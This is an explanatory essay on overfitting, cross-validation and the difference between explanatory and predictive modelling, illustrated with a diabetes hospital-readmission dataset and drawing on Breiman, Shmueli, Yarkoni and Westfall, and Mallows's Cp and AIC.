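# Statistics and machine learning: overfitting, cross-validation, and the difference between explaining and predicting

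## What a model, an error and a test are

Statistics and machine learning are overlapping disciplines that fit mathematical models to data. Statistics developed around explaining how an outcome comes about, including which circumstances go with it, how strongly, and how sure an analyst can be of the answer. Machine learning developed mostly within computer science and has concentrated on predicting outcomes in new cases. The statistician Leo Breiman described the division in 2001 as one between two cultures. The difference is clearest in how people check their models. Statisticians traditionally look at how well a model fits the data in hand and whether its assumptions hold, while machine-learning researchers set some of the data aside before fitting and measure the model's errors on it. A model can do well on one of these checks and poorly on the other.

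### Patients, records and a population

Hospitals want to know which patients will return within a month of going home. Strack, DeShazo and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates*, studied readmission among people with diabetes. They extracted records of 101,766 admissions to 130 American hospitals between 1999 and 2008 from Health Facts, a commercial data warehouse. Every admission lasted one to fourteen days and included a diabetes diagnosis. The records give the patient's age, sex and race, the diagnoses, the length of stay, the drugs, the number of hospital visits in the year before, and whether the patient returned within 30 days. Researchers have reused the data so often that *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026) calls it a de facto benchmark, so work from both traditions can be compared on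 the same patients.

Each row of such a file is an observation. Its inputs are what is known by the time the patient leaves hospital. Statisticians also call them predictors or covariates, and machine-learning researchers call them features. Its outcome, or output, is the thing to predict, here 1 if the patient returned within 30 days and 0 if not. The observations in hand make up the sample, and the population is the larger set of cases that the sample represents. Textbooks treat the population as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and outcomes, and the sample as draws from that distribution.

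In practice, somebody has to decide what population the sample represents. Hospitals joined Health Facts voluntarily, and all of them used one company's record system, so the sample is not a random selection of American hospitals. It best represents stays by diabetic patients at similar hospitals during those ten years.

### Parameters and loss

A model, in the sense that matters here, is a rule that turns inputs into a prediction. Strack and colleagues used logistic regression, which gives each patient a probability p of returning by way of the equation

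log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are the inputs and the b's are the parameters, numbers that the fitting procedure chooses from the data. The left-hand side, the log odds, can take any value, so p stays between 0 and 1 whatever the inputs are. People use "model" both for the equation before the b's are chosen and for the equation with their values filled in. "Fitted model" means the second.

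In Strack and colleagues' final model, the constant b₀ is −3.180 and the parameter for each day in hospital is 0.130. A patient at the reference level of every other variable is, for example, aged 30 to 60, has diabetes as the main diagnosis and is discharged to home. After four days in hospital, this patient's log odds are −3.180 + 4 × 0.130 = −2.66, a probability of 6.5%. After ten days, the probability is 13.2%.

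Fitting or judging a model requires a number for how bad a prediction was, called the loss. Squared error is a common choice. If the patient with a predicted risk of 6.5% returns, the squared error is (1 − 0.065)², about 0.87, and if not, it is 0.065², about 0.004. Another choice is the log loss, which is −log p for a patient who returns and −log(1 − p) for one who does not, where p is the predicted risk. For the same patient, the log loss is about 2.7 if they return and 0.07 if they do not. The two losses differ most on confident mistakes. If a patient with a predicted risk of 0.1% returns, the log loss is 6.9, while squared error on a probability can never exceed 1.

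### Training error and test error

The training data are the observations used to fit a model, and the training error is the fitted model's average loss on them:

training error = (1/n) × Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where n is the number of observations, f the fitted model and L the loss. It is easy to compute, but a hospital has little use for it, since it already knows which of those patients came back. The useful quantity is the test error, the fitted model's average loss on new observations from the same population. In symbols it is E[L(Y, f(X))], with f held fixed and the average running over fresh draws of X and Y. Nobody can calculate this exactly without the whole population, so analysts estimate it with a hold-out set: data set aside before fitting and used only to estimate test error. The average loss there is a fair estimate because the hold-out patients had no influence on the parameters.

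The test error of one fitted model is easy to confuse with the average test error of the procedure that produced it. The average test error is the mean of the test errors one would get by repeatedly drawing a new training set of the same size and fitting the model again. A sound procedure can still produce a poor model from an unlucky sample, as the course notes *Prediction Goals and Prediction Errors* point out. The notes also warn that authors use "test error" inconsistently, sometimes for the average over training sets and sometimes for the figure from one particular hold-out set. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) use "generalization risk" for the average loss over the population and "empirical risk" for the average loss over a finite data set.

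Training error is usually lower than test error, because the fitting procedure chose the parameters to make it low. *Predicting All-Cause Hospital Readmissions from Medical Claims Data of Hospitalised Patients* (Kadimisetty, Rajagopalan and SK, 2025) reports both training and test results for models fitted to 80% of about 40,000 admissions and tested on the rest. The measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who was not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random portions of the data, reached 0.85 on the training data and 0.67 on the test data. Logistic regression reached 0.716 and 0.663. The forest was far better on the training data but only slightly better on new patients. This problem is usually called overfitting, which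 means fitting noise peculiar to the training data. The results come from one split by a company's own analysts, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a gap in this direction is to be expected.

### Independent draws from one population

Applying results from a hold-out set to future patients requires an assumption. The chapter *Generalization* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives the standard version, which is that the training data and the test data are independent draws from identical distributions. The usual abbreviation is "IID". "Identical" means that future patients come from the same population as the sample. "Independent" means that, once the population is known, one observation gives no further information about another.

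The admissions in the diabetes file are not independent, because all 101,766 of them come from only 71,518 patients. A person's chronic illnesses and home circumstances carry over from one stay to the next. The statistician's usual formulas for margins of error treat every row as independent evidence, so they tend to make the margins too narrow. The machine-learning researcher's test is also affected. If a random split of the rows puts one of a patient's admissions in the training data and another in the hold-out set, the model's errors on that patient are a poor guide to its errors on new patients. Baygin and colleagues count independent units by what will be new when the model is used. In their example, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 independent units for any claim about new people.

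Strack and colleagues dealt with the problem by keeping only each patient's first admission. They also dropped stays that ended in death or discharge to a hospice, which left 69,984 patients. Later users of the public file arrive at slightly different totals. Another option is to keep the repeat admissions and treat each patient's records as a block. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) retains 99,343 admissions, keeps each patient's records on one side of any split, and resamples whole patients when it calculates uncertainty.

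Both solutions are legitimate, but they change the population. About 9% of first admissions led to a return within 30 days, compared with 11.4% of all admissions, because people who keep coming back contribute more rows. A hospital that plans to run a model at every discharge has a population closer to that of all admissions.

Neither solution addresses the dependence that probably exists between the outcomes of patients in the same hospital, who share doctors and discharge habits. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) mentions that the public file leaves out hospital identifiers, so nobody working from it can set whole hospitals aside to find out how much this matters. The assumption is a tolerable approximation for one more patient from these hospitals in these years, but much less reliable for a different hospital today.

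### Two routines on the same patients

Strack and colleagues followed the statistical routine to find out whether measuring HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the preceding months, was associated with fewer returns to hospital. In the raw figures, 8.7% of tested patients returned, compared with 9.4% of untested patients. To account for other differences between the patients, they built a logistic regression in four steps, beginning with the patients' characteristics, then adding the test, then adding interactions between pairs of variables. After each step they checked which terms were statistically significant, compared the fit with and without them, and removed variables one at a time to see how much the remaining coefficients (the parameters attached to the inputs) changed. Most changed little, but removing the variable for where the patient went on discharge changed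 the coefficient for time in hospital by 77%, a sign that the two variables contain related information.

This produces a table of coefficients. Among patients whose main diagnosis was diabetes, those with a high HbA1c result and a change of medication have a coefficient of −0.398 relative to patients without a test, which multiplies the odds of returning by about 0.67. The P value of 0.004 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.88 for that multiplier. Such intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, provided that the observations are independent and the equation has the right form. Many medical papers print the interval directly. *Applicability of a previously validated readmission predictive index in medical patients*, a Singapore study of 127,550 patients, gives an odds ratio of 4.88, with an interval of 4.57 to 5.22, for patients who score 10 or more on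 a readmission index.

We look at residuals, the differences between outcomes and predictions, because of the proviso about the equation. A single residual is nearly useless when the outcome can only be 0 or 1. The usual remedy is the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts patients by predicted risk, divides them into ten groups, and compares the number of returns in each group with the number the model predicts. The Singapore model passed (P = 0.107). Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, ran the test on a logistic regression fitted to 34,993 of the diabetes patients. With ten groups the P value was 0.041, which counts against the model by the usual 5% standard. With twenty or more groups it was between 0.10 and 0.50, so the verdict on the same fit can depend on how many groups the analyst chooses.

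Nakatani and Hashimoto (2026), in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons*, used the machine-learning routine on almost the same cohort. They split 69,973 patients at random into 46,648 for fitting and 23,325 to hold out. They fitted an ordinary logistic regression, a lasso (logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks the coefficients, some of them to zero) and a random forest to the larger group. The lasso and the forest have hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the strength of the penalty, that the analyst must choose before fitting the parameters. Nakatani and Hashimoto chose them by cross-validation, which splits the data repeatedly, using only the larger group. They computed a predicted risk for each held-out patient only after this.

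The average squared error on the held-out patients, called the Brier score when the predictions are probabilities, was 0.0799 for logistic regression, 0.0798 for the lasso and 0.0801 for the forest. The AUCs were 0.620, 0.621 and 0.618. Giving every patient the same 9% risk would score about 0.082, so none of the three predicts well. Nakatani and Hashimoto give a 95% interval of 0.077 to 0.083 for the logistic regression's score and state that it treats the fitted model as fixed. The interval is therefore for the test error of that one model and does not include how much the score would vary if they drew new training data and refitted the model.

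This routine doesn't require a table of coefficients or an argument that the equation has the right form. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says "Anything goes on the training set"; models are judged by their ranking on the test set. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), two psychologists who wanted their field to adopt the practice, complained that psychologists usually judge a model by its goodness of fit or by the size and direction of its coefficients, neither of which guarantees accurate predictions for new people.

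The diabetes results support them. A P value of 0.004 is compatible with an AUC of 0.62, because data on 70,000 patients can give a quite precise estimate of a modest average difference even when each patient's outcome is hard to predict. Likewise, the three Brier scores don't show whether HbA1c testing is associated with fewer readmissions.

Statistics and machine learning share methods. Nakatani and Hashimoto are biostatisticians, and logistic regression appears in both routines and is fitted the same way in each. If the model gives a patient probability p of returning, it assigns probability p to the outcome of a patient who returned and 1 − p to that of a patient who did not. Statisticians choose the parameters that maximise the product of these probabilities, called the likelihood. The negative logarithm of that product is the sum of the log losses, so maximising the likelihood is the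 same as minimising the training log loss. Fokoué (2025) uses this identity in *No Intelligence Without Statistics* as part of a case that machine learning is statistical at its core.

The newer methods also don't always predict much better than the older ones. Iwagami, Inokuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of machine-learning and logistic regression models*, fitted models to discharges from 38 Japanese hospitals in 2015–2017 and tested them on discharges from 2018. With 1,543 input variables, boosted trees (many small decision trees, each added to correct the errors of those before it) had an AUC of 0.764. Lasso logistic regression had an AUC of 0.755, higher than a random forest and a neural network.

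The checks can also be combined. Ebrahim kept the fitted logistic regression unchanged and examined its grouped residuals, as a statistician would, but on the held-out half of the patients. Among the tenth of patients at highest predicted risk, the model predicted that 16.9% would return and 15.2% did, a comparison that neither an AUC nor a coefficient table would have shown.

The aims of explaining and predicting are harder to combine. Strack and colleagues needed the HbA1c terms in their model whether or not those terms improved its predictions, because the study was about HbA1c. Someone building a warning system for a hospital ward can drop any variable that does not lower the test error.

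## Deciding whether to describe, predict or explain

An analyst with the diabetes records could describe them, for instance by reporting how readmission rates differ between patients with and without an HbA1c test. They could also predict which of next month's patients will be readmitted, or try to explain readmission by working out whether testing more patients would prevent some of it. All three can start from the same logistic regression, but they differ in which variables belong in it and in what counts as success, so the analyst has to choose between them before modelling. Analysts who don't choose first tend to fit a model for one purpose and report it as if it served another.

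### Two cultures

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) pictured data as the product of a black box in which nature turns inputs into outcomes. People analyse data either to predict future outcomes or to learn how nature connects the outcomes to the inputs. Members of what Breiman called the data modelling culture pursue both goals by assuming a form for the inside of the box, such as a linear or logistic regression with random noise, and estimating its parameters. Members of the algorithmic modelling culture leave the inside of the box unknown and look for any function of the inputs that predicts the outcome well in new cases.

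Breiman estimated, without a survey, that 98% of statisticians were data modellers. In a comment published with Breiman's paper, the statistician Brad Efron said the prediction culture was "a lot bigger than 2%", at least around Stanford.

Breiman had formed these views during thirteen years as a consultant, and two projects for the US Environmental Protection Agency illustrate them. In the mid-1970s the agency wanted to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead, because smog warnings went out in the morning and would have worked better half a day earlier. The project team had seven years of data on more than 450 weather variables. They fitted large linear regressions to the first five years, pruned them, added squared terms and interactions, pruned again, and tested the result on the last two years. The project failed because the final equation raised too many false alarms.

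The other project aimed to detect chlorine, since many toxic compounds contain it or a related element. The agency could cheaply obtain a compound's mass spectrum (a record of the weights of the fragments it breaks into), but only a trained chemist could work out the structure from it. Breiman used 25,000 compounds of known structure for training and another 5,000 for testing. Standard statistical methods worked poorly because spectra vary in length. A decision tree that drew on 1,500 yes-no questions about a spectrum identified compounds with and without chlorine with 95% accuracy. Breiman wrote the questions after studying how chlorine appears in spectra, so the method used a lot of chemistry but no equation for how the spectra arise.

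Breiman's main complaint was that statisticians fit a data model and then read its coefficients as facts about the world, when "the conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". If the model imitates nature badly, the conclusions may be wrong. For example, in a study of sex discrimination in university salaries, a statistician regressed faculty salaries on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient for gender was significant at the 5% level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, although nobody had checked whether a linear equation could have produced the salaries or whether the data could answer the question.

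Standard goodness-of-fit tests can miss a wrong model. In Breiman's simulated regression with seven inputs, they did not reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely nonlinear. Breiman advises finding the most accurate predictor first and then trying to understand why it works. He bases this on the stronger claim that models which predict better also give more reliable information about the mechanism.

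### Replies from Cox and Efron

David Cox, who had introduced one of the standard regressions for survival times, disagreed with most of this. He preferred to start from a question or a scientific hypothesis, whereas Breiman seemed to start from data. Cox accepted that a black box may be the better choice when the cases to predict closely resemble those already in the data, as in short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting. But much prediction is for conditions unlike those in the data. Cox's examples were the future course of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, in the United Kingdom, and the effect on American cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. If X-ray use has never fallen by 10%, there are no held-out data on which to test that prediction, so a forecaster needs some idea of how radiation leads to cancer, and evidence from other sources.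 Cox also suspected that weak conclusions come more often from poor data and study design than from the method of analysis.

In a rejoinder, Breiman conceded much of this. Breiman agreed with starting from a question, since every consulting project had begun with an objective, and also agreed that a simple model combining the available data with subject knowledge is a reasonable basis for a policy decision that cannot wait for better data. The remaining disagreement was over whether data models should be the default for everything else. Breiman looked up a worked example in a book by Cox and Nanny Wermuth, a study of psychological and social factors in the glucose control of 68 diabetic patients. Cox and Wermuth reported an R² (the share of the outcome's variance that a model accounts for) of 0.34 and called it reasonably large for the field, but they did not estimate how well the model would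 predict for other patients.

Efron raised different objections. He wrote that new methods always look better than old ones, because it is hard to run a fair comparison and easy to put more effort into tuning the new method. He added that complicated methods are harder to criticise, and that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. Any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly will satisfy the post office, but the ultimate goal of most statistical surveys is to identify causal factors. Efron also pointed out that ordinary inference is a kind of prediction. If drug A beat drug B in 20 patients, the statistician asks whether it would do so in all possible patients.

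Breiman replied that a model has to predict reasonably well before anyone should trust the causes it identifies. One data set in the paper covers 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died. Predicting that every patient survives gives an error rate of 20.6%, and logistic regression only lowered it to 17.4%. An analyst who never computed these error rates might have trusted the regression's list of important variables.

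This is sound as a warning, and the diabetes results support it. The converse is harder to defend. A low error on held-out cases shows that a model works for cases of that kind, but Cox's X-ray question is about what happens when somebody changes one of the inputs. Breiman agreed that such questions require subject knowledge, but the advice to seek accuracy first doesn't include a way to recognise them.

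### Four contrasts

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, starts from the purpose of the analysis. She defines explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test causal hypotheses, usually about abstract concepts, such as trust or poverty, that researchers measure indirectly. Predictive modelling uses a model or algorithm to predict new or future observations. Descriptive modelling summarises the data compactly, without aiming to explain causes or make forecasts. Strack and colleagues' study of HbA1c testing is descriptive in this sense because it estimates an association, although a hospital would mainly want to know whether testing makes a difference.

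Shmueli noticed that social scientists rarely test causal hypotheses with experiments or methods designed for causal inference. They mostly fit ordinary regressions to observational data and rely on their theory to justify a causal interpretation. Her observation describes common practice but does little to justify it, since a theory can be wrong about which variables are causes, and an ordinary regression may fit just as well when the theory is wrong.

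She then contrasts explaining and predicting on four dimensions: causation versus association, theory versus data, retrospective versus prospective, and bias versus variance. Each affects practical decisions in an analysis.

An explanatory model has to represent a cause and its effect, while a predictive model needs only an association, so the two may need different variables. One of Shmueli's examples is a study of 461 coin auctions on eBay, in which Lucking-Reiley and colleagues wanted to know what determines the final price. The number of bids probably affects the price, but they left it out because it depends partly on the features whose effects they wanted to measure, such as the minimum bid. Someone forecasting the price halfway through an auction could use the number of bids so far. Checking for strong correlation between inputs also matters more when the goal is to explain, because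 a regression struggles to separate the effects of such inputs, though its predictions may be just as good.

In explanatory work, researchers start with a theory and keep the equation close to it so that they can interpret the coefficients, which favours regression. Forecasters can let the data determine the form of the model, so they can also use neural networks, nearest-neighbour methods (which predict from the most similar past cases) and blends of many models. The film rental company Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own system. A team from AT&T, later part of the winning group, found it useful to know which films a person had chosen to rate, regardless of the ratings they gave. Information about actors and directors did not improve the team's best models. A researcher explaining why people like certain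 films could hardly leave out the films' attributes, and would have no use for a blend of models that nobody can interpret.

Validation also depends on whether the goal is to explain or predict. Explanatory researchers test whether a questionnaire measures the intended concept and whether the equation adequately represents the theory, while forecasters check for overfitting.

Explanatory modelling is also retrospective, testing existing hypotheses on events that have already happened, while predictive modelling is prospective, so every input has to be available when the prediction is made. Shmueli gives the example of wine. The characteristics of the barrel may help to explain why a vintage turned out well, but they can't be used to predict its quality while the grapes are still on the vine. Likewise, an economist can explain airfares by the oil price in the same month, but has to use an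 earlier oil price, or forecast the oil price as well, to forecast fares. Some methods can't be used for prediction at all, such as a moving average centred on the period of interest, which needs data from after that period.

Explanatory researchers mostly want to remove bias, because a model that is wrong on average misrepresents the theory, however stable its estimates are. Forecasters care about the total error, and will accept some bias if it reduces the variance by more. Shmueli shows that, for this reason, a regression that leaves out a genuine cause can predict better than the correct equation. Methods such as the lasso accept bias to reduce variance, so they suit forecasting better than explanation. Hold-out sets are less common in explanatory work because setting data aside reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that is really there.

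Researchers often confuse explaining with predicting. Shmueli reports that she and Otto Koppius searched 1,072 papers published between 1990 and 2006 in two leading information-systems journals. They found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, and only seven of these did proper predictive modelling or testing. The count covers one field and is now old. Shmueli also found researchers in ecology, economics and epidemiology who inferred predictive power from R² or the size of a coefficient, both calculated on the data used for fitting. She found these examples in a cursory search, so they show that the mistake is widespread across fields but not how common it is in each.

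Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive power as separate dimensions rather than opposites, and asks researchers to report where a model stands on both. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, predicted well enough for sailors to navigate by it for centuries, even though it wrongly had the Sun and planets going round the Earth.

### Putting prediction first

Yarkoni and Westfall argued that in many cases psychologists should make prediction their main goal and explanation a secondary one. In their view, psychology has produced many intricate theories of mental mechanisms with little or no demonstrated ability to predict what people will do.

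They argue partly from failed replications. When other researchers repeat a published experiment and the effect disappears, the original model has failed to predict new data, and a routine test on new data would have exposed many such failures earlier. They also argue that human behaviour may have so many small causes that no model is both accurate and simple enough to understand. A researcher who insists on a simple explanation can't know beforehand whether one exists.

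They also think that many questions in psychology are already about prediction. Researchers had long asked whether a person's Facebook profile reveals their personality, and usually answered by listing significant correlations. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel instead built a model that predicted the personality scores of more than 58,000 users from the pages they had "liked". In cross-validation, the correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.29 for conscientiousness to 0.43 for openness to experience. These results show directly how much the profiles reveal about each trait.

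Yarkoni and Westfall's other main example could be useful in court. Rissman, Greely and Wagner scanned the brains of 20 people who were looking at a mixture of new faces and faces they had studied an hour before. A model could predict from the scans whether a participant believed they had seen a face, with up to 90% accuracy, but it could not reliably predict whether they really had. Yarkoni and Westfall acknowledge that 20 people is a small sample. Still, a lawyer who wants to use a brain scan as evidence of what a witness saw needs a measure of predictive accuracy like this, and would find a significant difference in average brain activity much less useful.

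*Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* makes a more moderate proposal than its title suggests. It argues that psychologists should shift some of their effort towards prediction without abandoning explanation, and that well-designed randomised experiments should remain the standard for causal conclusions. According to the paper, a period of attention to prediction should eventually lead to better explanations.

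"Prediction" can mean predicting an outcome Y after observing that X has the value x, written P(Y | X = x), or predicting Y after someone has intervened to set X to x, written P(Y | do(X = x)). Cross-validation on observational data measures accuracy only for the first kind of prediction.

One of Yarkoni and Westfall's own examples shows this difficulty. Conscientiousness correlates at 0.19 with academic performance, and they remark that the finding seems important largely because it could lead to better educational outcomes. They recommend that applied psychologists report cross-validated accuracy for such findings. A school could use that figure to judge how well it can identify students likely to struggle, but it still would not know whether a programme that made students more conscientious would raise their grades. Their concession about experiments covers the question of whether the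 programme would work. It also excludes much of applied psychology from their main proposal, because so much of the field is about changing people's behaviour.

### Crossing explanation with prediction

*Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (Hofman, Watts, Yarkoni and colleagues, 2021) addresses this ambiguity by classifying research by two questions. The first is whether the researcher cares about the role of particular variables or about predicting the outcome as well as possible. The second is whether the results need to hold only under the conditions that produced the data, or also after an intervention or another change in them. The answers give four kinds of modelling, shown here with questions about the diabetes patients.

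| | Conditions stay the same | Conditions change, or somebody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| **Interest in particular variables** | Descriptive modelling: how do readmission rates differ between tested and untested patients? | Explanatory modelling: would testing more patients reduce readmissions? |
| **Interest in predicting outcomes** | Predictive modelling: which patients at these hospitals are likely to return? | Integrative modelling: which patients would return if the hospital tested everyone? |

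Most research falls under the first three headings. Hofman and colleagues called for more integrative modelling, in which researchers take account of causes when trying to predict outcomes under conditions they have not yet seen. They also asked researchers to label their work by type, which would help readers of the 52 information-systems papers a good deal.

Both of Cox's examples fit in the scheme's right-hand column, the X-ray question because it is about an intervention and the CJD forecast because an epidemic's later years may not resemble its early ones. They also show a weakness of the scheme, which puts interventions and other changes in the same column even though they require different evidence. A readmission model may stay accurate when a hospital in another city adopts it and still be entirely wrong about the effect of HbA1c testing.

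### An umbrella and a rain dance

The kind of model a decision requires depends on what the action is supposed to change. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares someone who sees clouds and has to decide whether to take an umbrella with someone who faces a drought and has to decide whether to pay for a rain dance.

Suppose carrying an umbrella is as bad as losing 2 units and getting wet is as bad as losing 10. If p is the chance of rain, the umbrella is worth taking when 10p is greater than 2, which means when p is above 20%. A good forecast of p is enough to make this decision, even if the forecaster found a pattern in old records without understanding the weather. The decision also relies on one causal fact, that umbrellas keep people dry, but we already know that.

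For the rain dance, let b be the value of rain to the farmer and k the price of the dance. The dance is worth paying for when

(p₁ − p₀) × b > k,

where p₁ is the chance of rain if the farmer pays for the dance and p₀ the chance if not. The difference p₁ − p₀ is the causal effect of dancing. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain gives no hint of its size.

Records of past dances could mislead a farmer who is deciding whether to pay for one. Suppose that villagers dance mostly when clouds are gathering, and that rain follows on 60% of the days with a dance and 20% of the days without one. A forecaster who cannot see the sky could make better predictions by asking whether there was a dance. But the clouds may account for the whole difference, in which case paying for a dance under a clear sky would not make rain any more likely.

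Kleinberg and colleagues express both decisions in one equation. If π is the payoff, x the action and y the outcome, then

dπ/dx = ∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂y) × (∂y/∂x).

The term ∂π/∂x is the direct value of the action. It depends on y, since an umbrella is worth more if it rains, so evaluating it requires predicting y. The term ∂y/∂x is the effect of the action on the outcome. An umbrella has no effect on the rain, so the second half of the equation is zero, whereas the only reason to do a rain dance is its effect on the rain.

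Their main application was hip and knee replacement among older Americans. The operation brings months of pain and rehabilitation before the patient benefits, so it does little for someone who will soon die of another illness. Choosing patients for it is largely an umbrella problem, if the operation hardly changes how long they live. Pereira (2025), in *Predictive economics*, lists credit scoring, admissions and selecting tax returns for audit as other decisions that depend on prediction.

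Pereira also repeats a warning that the economist Robert Lucas gave in 1976. Models that ignore the structure behind a relationship may fail when policy changes, particularly if people adapt to the new policy. For example, a model may predict tax evasion accurately from past returns, but once evaders learn which entries attract an audit, they can fill in the form differently. The tax authority's action then affects the outcome it was predicting, so the second half of the equation is no longer zero.

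### How practice is moving

Some statisticians now want their field to judge itself more by what its models can do. *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026) records a public discussion at the main American statistics conference in 2024. Eric Xing, one of the panellists, divided the tasks of statistics into prediction and the discovery of mechanisms or causes, and said that "understanding" has little substance unless it leads to one of them. Xing's main example was large language models, which perform well on many tasks although their builders assume very little about how the data arose. Abel Rodriguez put more weight on what statisticians already do well, including measuring uncertainty and thinking about how data came to be collected.

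In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of publications from 1990 to 2025 for 255 techniques, including linear and logistic regression, and found 4.9 million papers. Logistic regression was the most common technique over the whole period, appearing in 11% of the papers. The shares of both linear and logistic regression have fallen since 2016, while deep learning (neural networks with many layers) has grown very quickly since 2015. Since 2022 the fastest growth has been in large language models, which researchers usually obtain from a company and cannot inspect. Méndez Isla and colleagues conclude that science is moving from inference to prediction, even in health and social research, where people have traditionally expected models to be interpretable.

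The figures are less clear than that because they are mostly shares of a rapidly growing total, so regression's share can fall while the number of papers that use it rises. The result for the social sciences also depends on the comparison. Regression declines markedly there in yearly figures for broad domains. But in a field-by-field comparison of the years up to 2015 with the years since, its share holds steady or grows slightly in the social sciences, business, economics and the humanities.

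The larger problem is that Méndez Isla and colleagues infer a paper's aim from its technique. They count linear regression, logistic regression and principal component analysis (which compresses many variables into a few) as inference, and boosting and neural networks as prediction, regardless of what researchers used them for. Yet Nakatani and Hashimoto used logistic regression on the diabetes patients only to predict, and Shmueli describes principal component analysis as a tool for both purposes. Méndez Isla and colleagues themselves used it as a step in drawing a map of their 4.9 million papers.

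An older example comes from Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, who also commented on Breiman's paper. He used logistic regression to build a scorecard with 162 coefficients, only one of which was statistically significant. The confidence intervals were useless, but he kept the model because it did well on the test sample. Under the 2026 classification, this work would count as inference.

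## Overfitting, bias and variance

Hoadley could defend a scorecard with 162 coefficients because it did well on a test sample. A good fit to the training data would not have justified it, because adding an input to a regression can never raise the training error. The fitting procedure could give the new input a coefficient of zero and leave the predictions unchanged. In practice the coefficient is almost never zero, because nearly any variable has some chance association with the outcome in a finite sample. Training error therefore keeps falling as inputs are added, even when test error has started to rise.

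### The gap between training and test error

For linear regression, the expected gap has an exact formula. Suppose that n outcomes are each a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise with variance 1, and that an analyst fits p parameters by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors. The noise in the outcomes is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. By adjusting p parameters, the procedure can reproduce any pattern in a p-dimensional part of that space, so it absorbs whatever noise lies there and leaves the rest as residuals. The noise has an average squared size of 1 in every direction, so the fit absorbs p units out of n on average:

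expected training error = (n − p)/n = 1 − p/n.

Now suppose that new outcomes arise at the same inputs. Their fresh noise contributes n units of error. The p units of old noise are still in the predictions, where they are simply mistakes. The old and new noise are independent, so the two amounts add up:

expected error on new outcomes = (n + p)/n = 1 + p/n.

With 50 observations and 20 parameters, the expected error is 0.60 on the training data and 1.40 on new outcomes. The true equation would have an expected error of 1, so the regression looks more accurate than the true equation on its training data, but its expected error on new outcomes is 40% higher.

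Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give a version of this result that covers any fitting procedure judged by squared error:

expected gap = (2/n) × Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ),

where ŷᵢ is the prediction for observation i and Cov is the covariance. The gap is large when each prediction follows its own training outcome closely. In least squares the covariances add up to p times the noise variance σ², so the gap is 2σ²p/n, even if the equation has the wrong form.

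New patients usually have new inputs as well as new outcomes. Some will have combinations of inputs that were rare in the training data, and the absorbed noise causes larger prediction errors for them. If the inputs follow a normal distribution and the equation is right, the expected test error is 1 + p/(n − p − 1), which is about 1.69 for n = 50 observations and p = 20 parameters. With 40 parameters, the expected test error rises to 5.44, while the training error falls to 0.20.

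### Mallows's Cp and AIC

If the expected gap is known, an analyst can add it to the training error and get an estimate of the error on new outcomes without setting any data aside. Colin Mallows proposed this for least squares in 1973:

Cp = training error + 2σ²p/n.

In the example, Cp averages 0.60 + 0.80 = 1.40, which is the correct value. Cp can also be used to choose inputs. An extra parameter is worth including only if it reduces the sum of squared errors by more than 2σ², whereas a variable unrelated to the outcome reduces it by σ² on average.

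Hirotugu Akaike's information criterion, AIC, from the same year, applies the idea to models fitted by maximum likelihood. It is usually written as 2p minus twice the log likelihood. Dividing by 2n gives the average training log loss plus p/n, so AIC is also a training error plus a penalty for each parameter. For linear regression with normal noise of known variance, AIC and Cp rank models identically. For a logistic regression with 50 parameters, fitted to the 46,648 diabetes patients in Nakatani and Hashimoto's training data, the penalty would add about 0.001 to a log loss of about 0.3, so overfitting is a minor problem at that ratio of patients to parameters.

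Both corrections have limits. Cp estimates the error at the old inputs, so in the example it gives 1.40 when the error for new patients is 1.69. Rosset and Tibshirani derived a version for new inputs, which adds the other 0.29. In their simulations it worked very well when the true relationship was linear and very badly when it was not, because a wrong equation can be further off at new inputs than at old ones and the correction does not account for this. The analyst also needs to know σ². When there are half as many parameters as observations, estimating σ² from the same residuals makes the corrected figure's variance roughly 16 times as large. Cross-validation does not require a correct equation or a known σ², because it measures the error on observations left out of the fit.

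### Twenty predictors and fifty people

Psychologists report R² more often than squared error, and the gap between R² in the sample and R² on new people can be large. Yarkoni and Westfall consider a sample of 50 people with 20 predictors, each of which correlates 0.1 with the outcome and 0.1 with every other predictor. An equation fitted to such a sample has an average R² of 0.45 in that sample and 0.02 on new people. The best possible equation, fitted to the whole population, would have an R² of 0.07. (They call the predictors uncorrelated, but the population R² would then be 20 × 0.1² = 0.20, not 0.07.)

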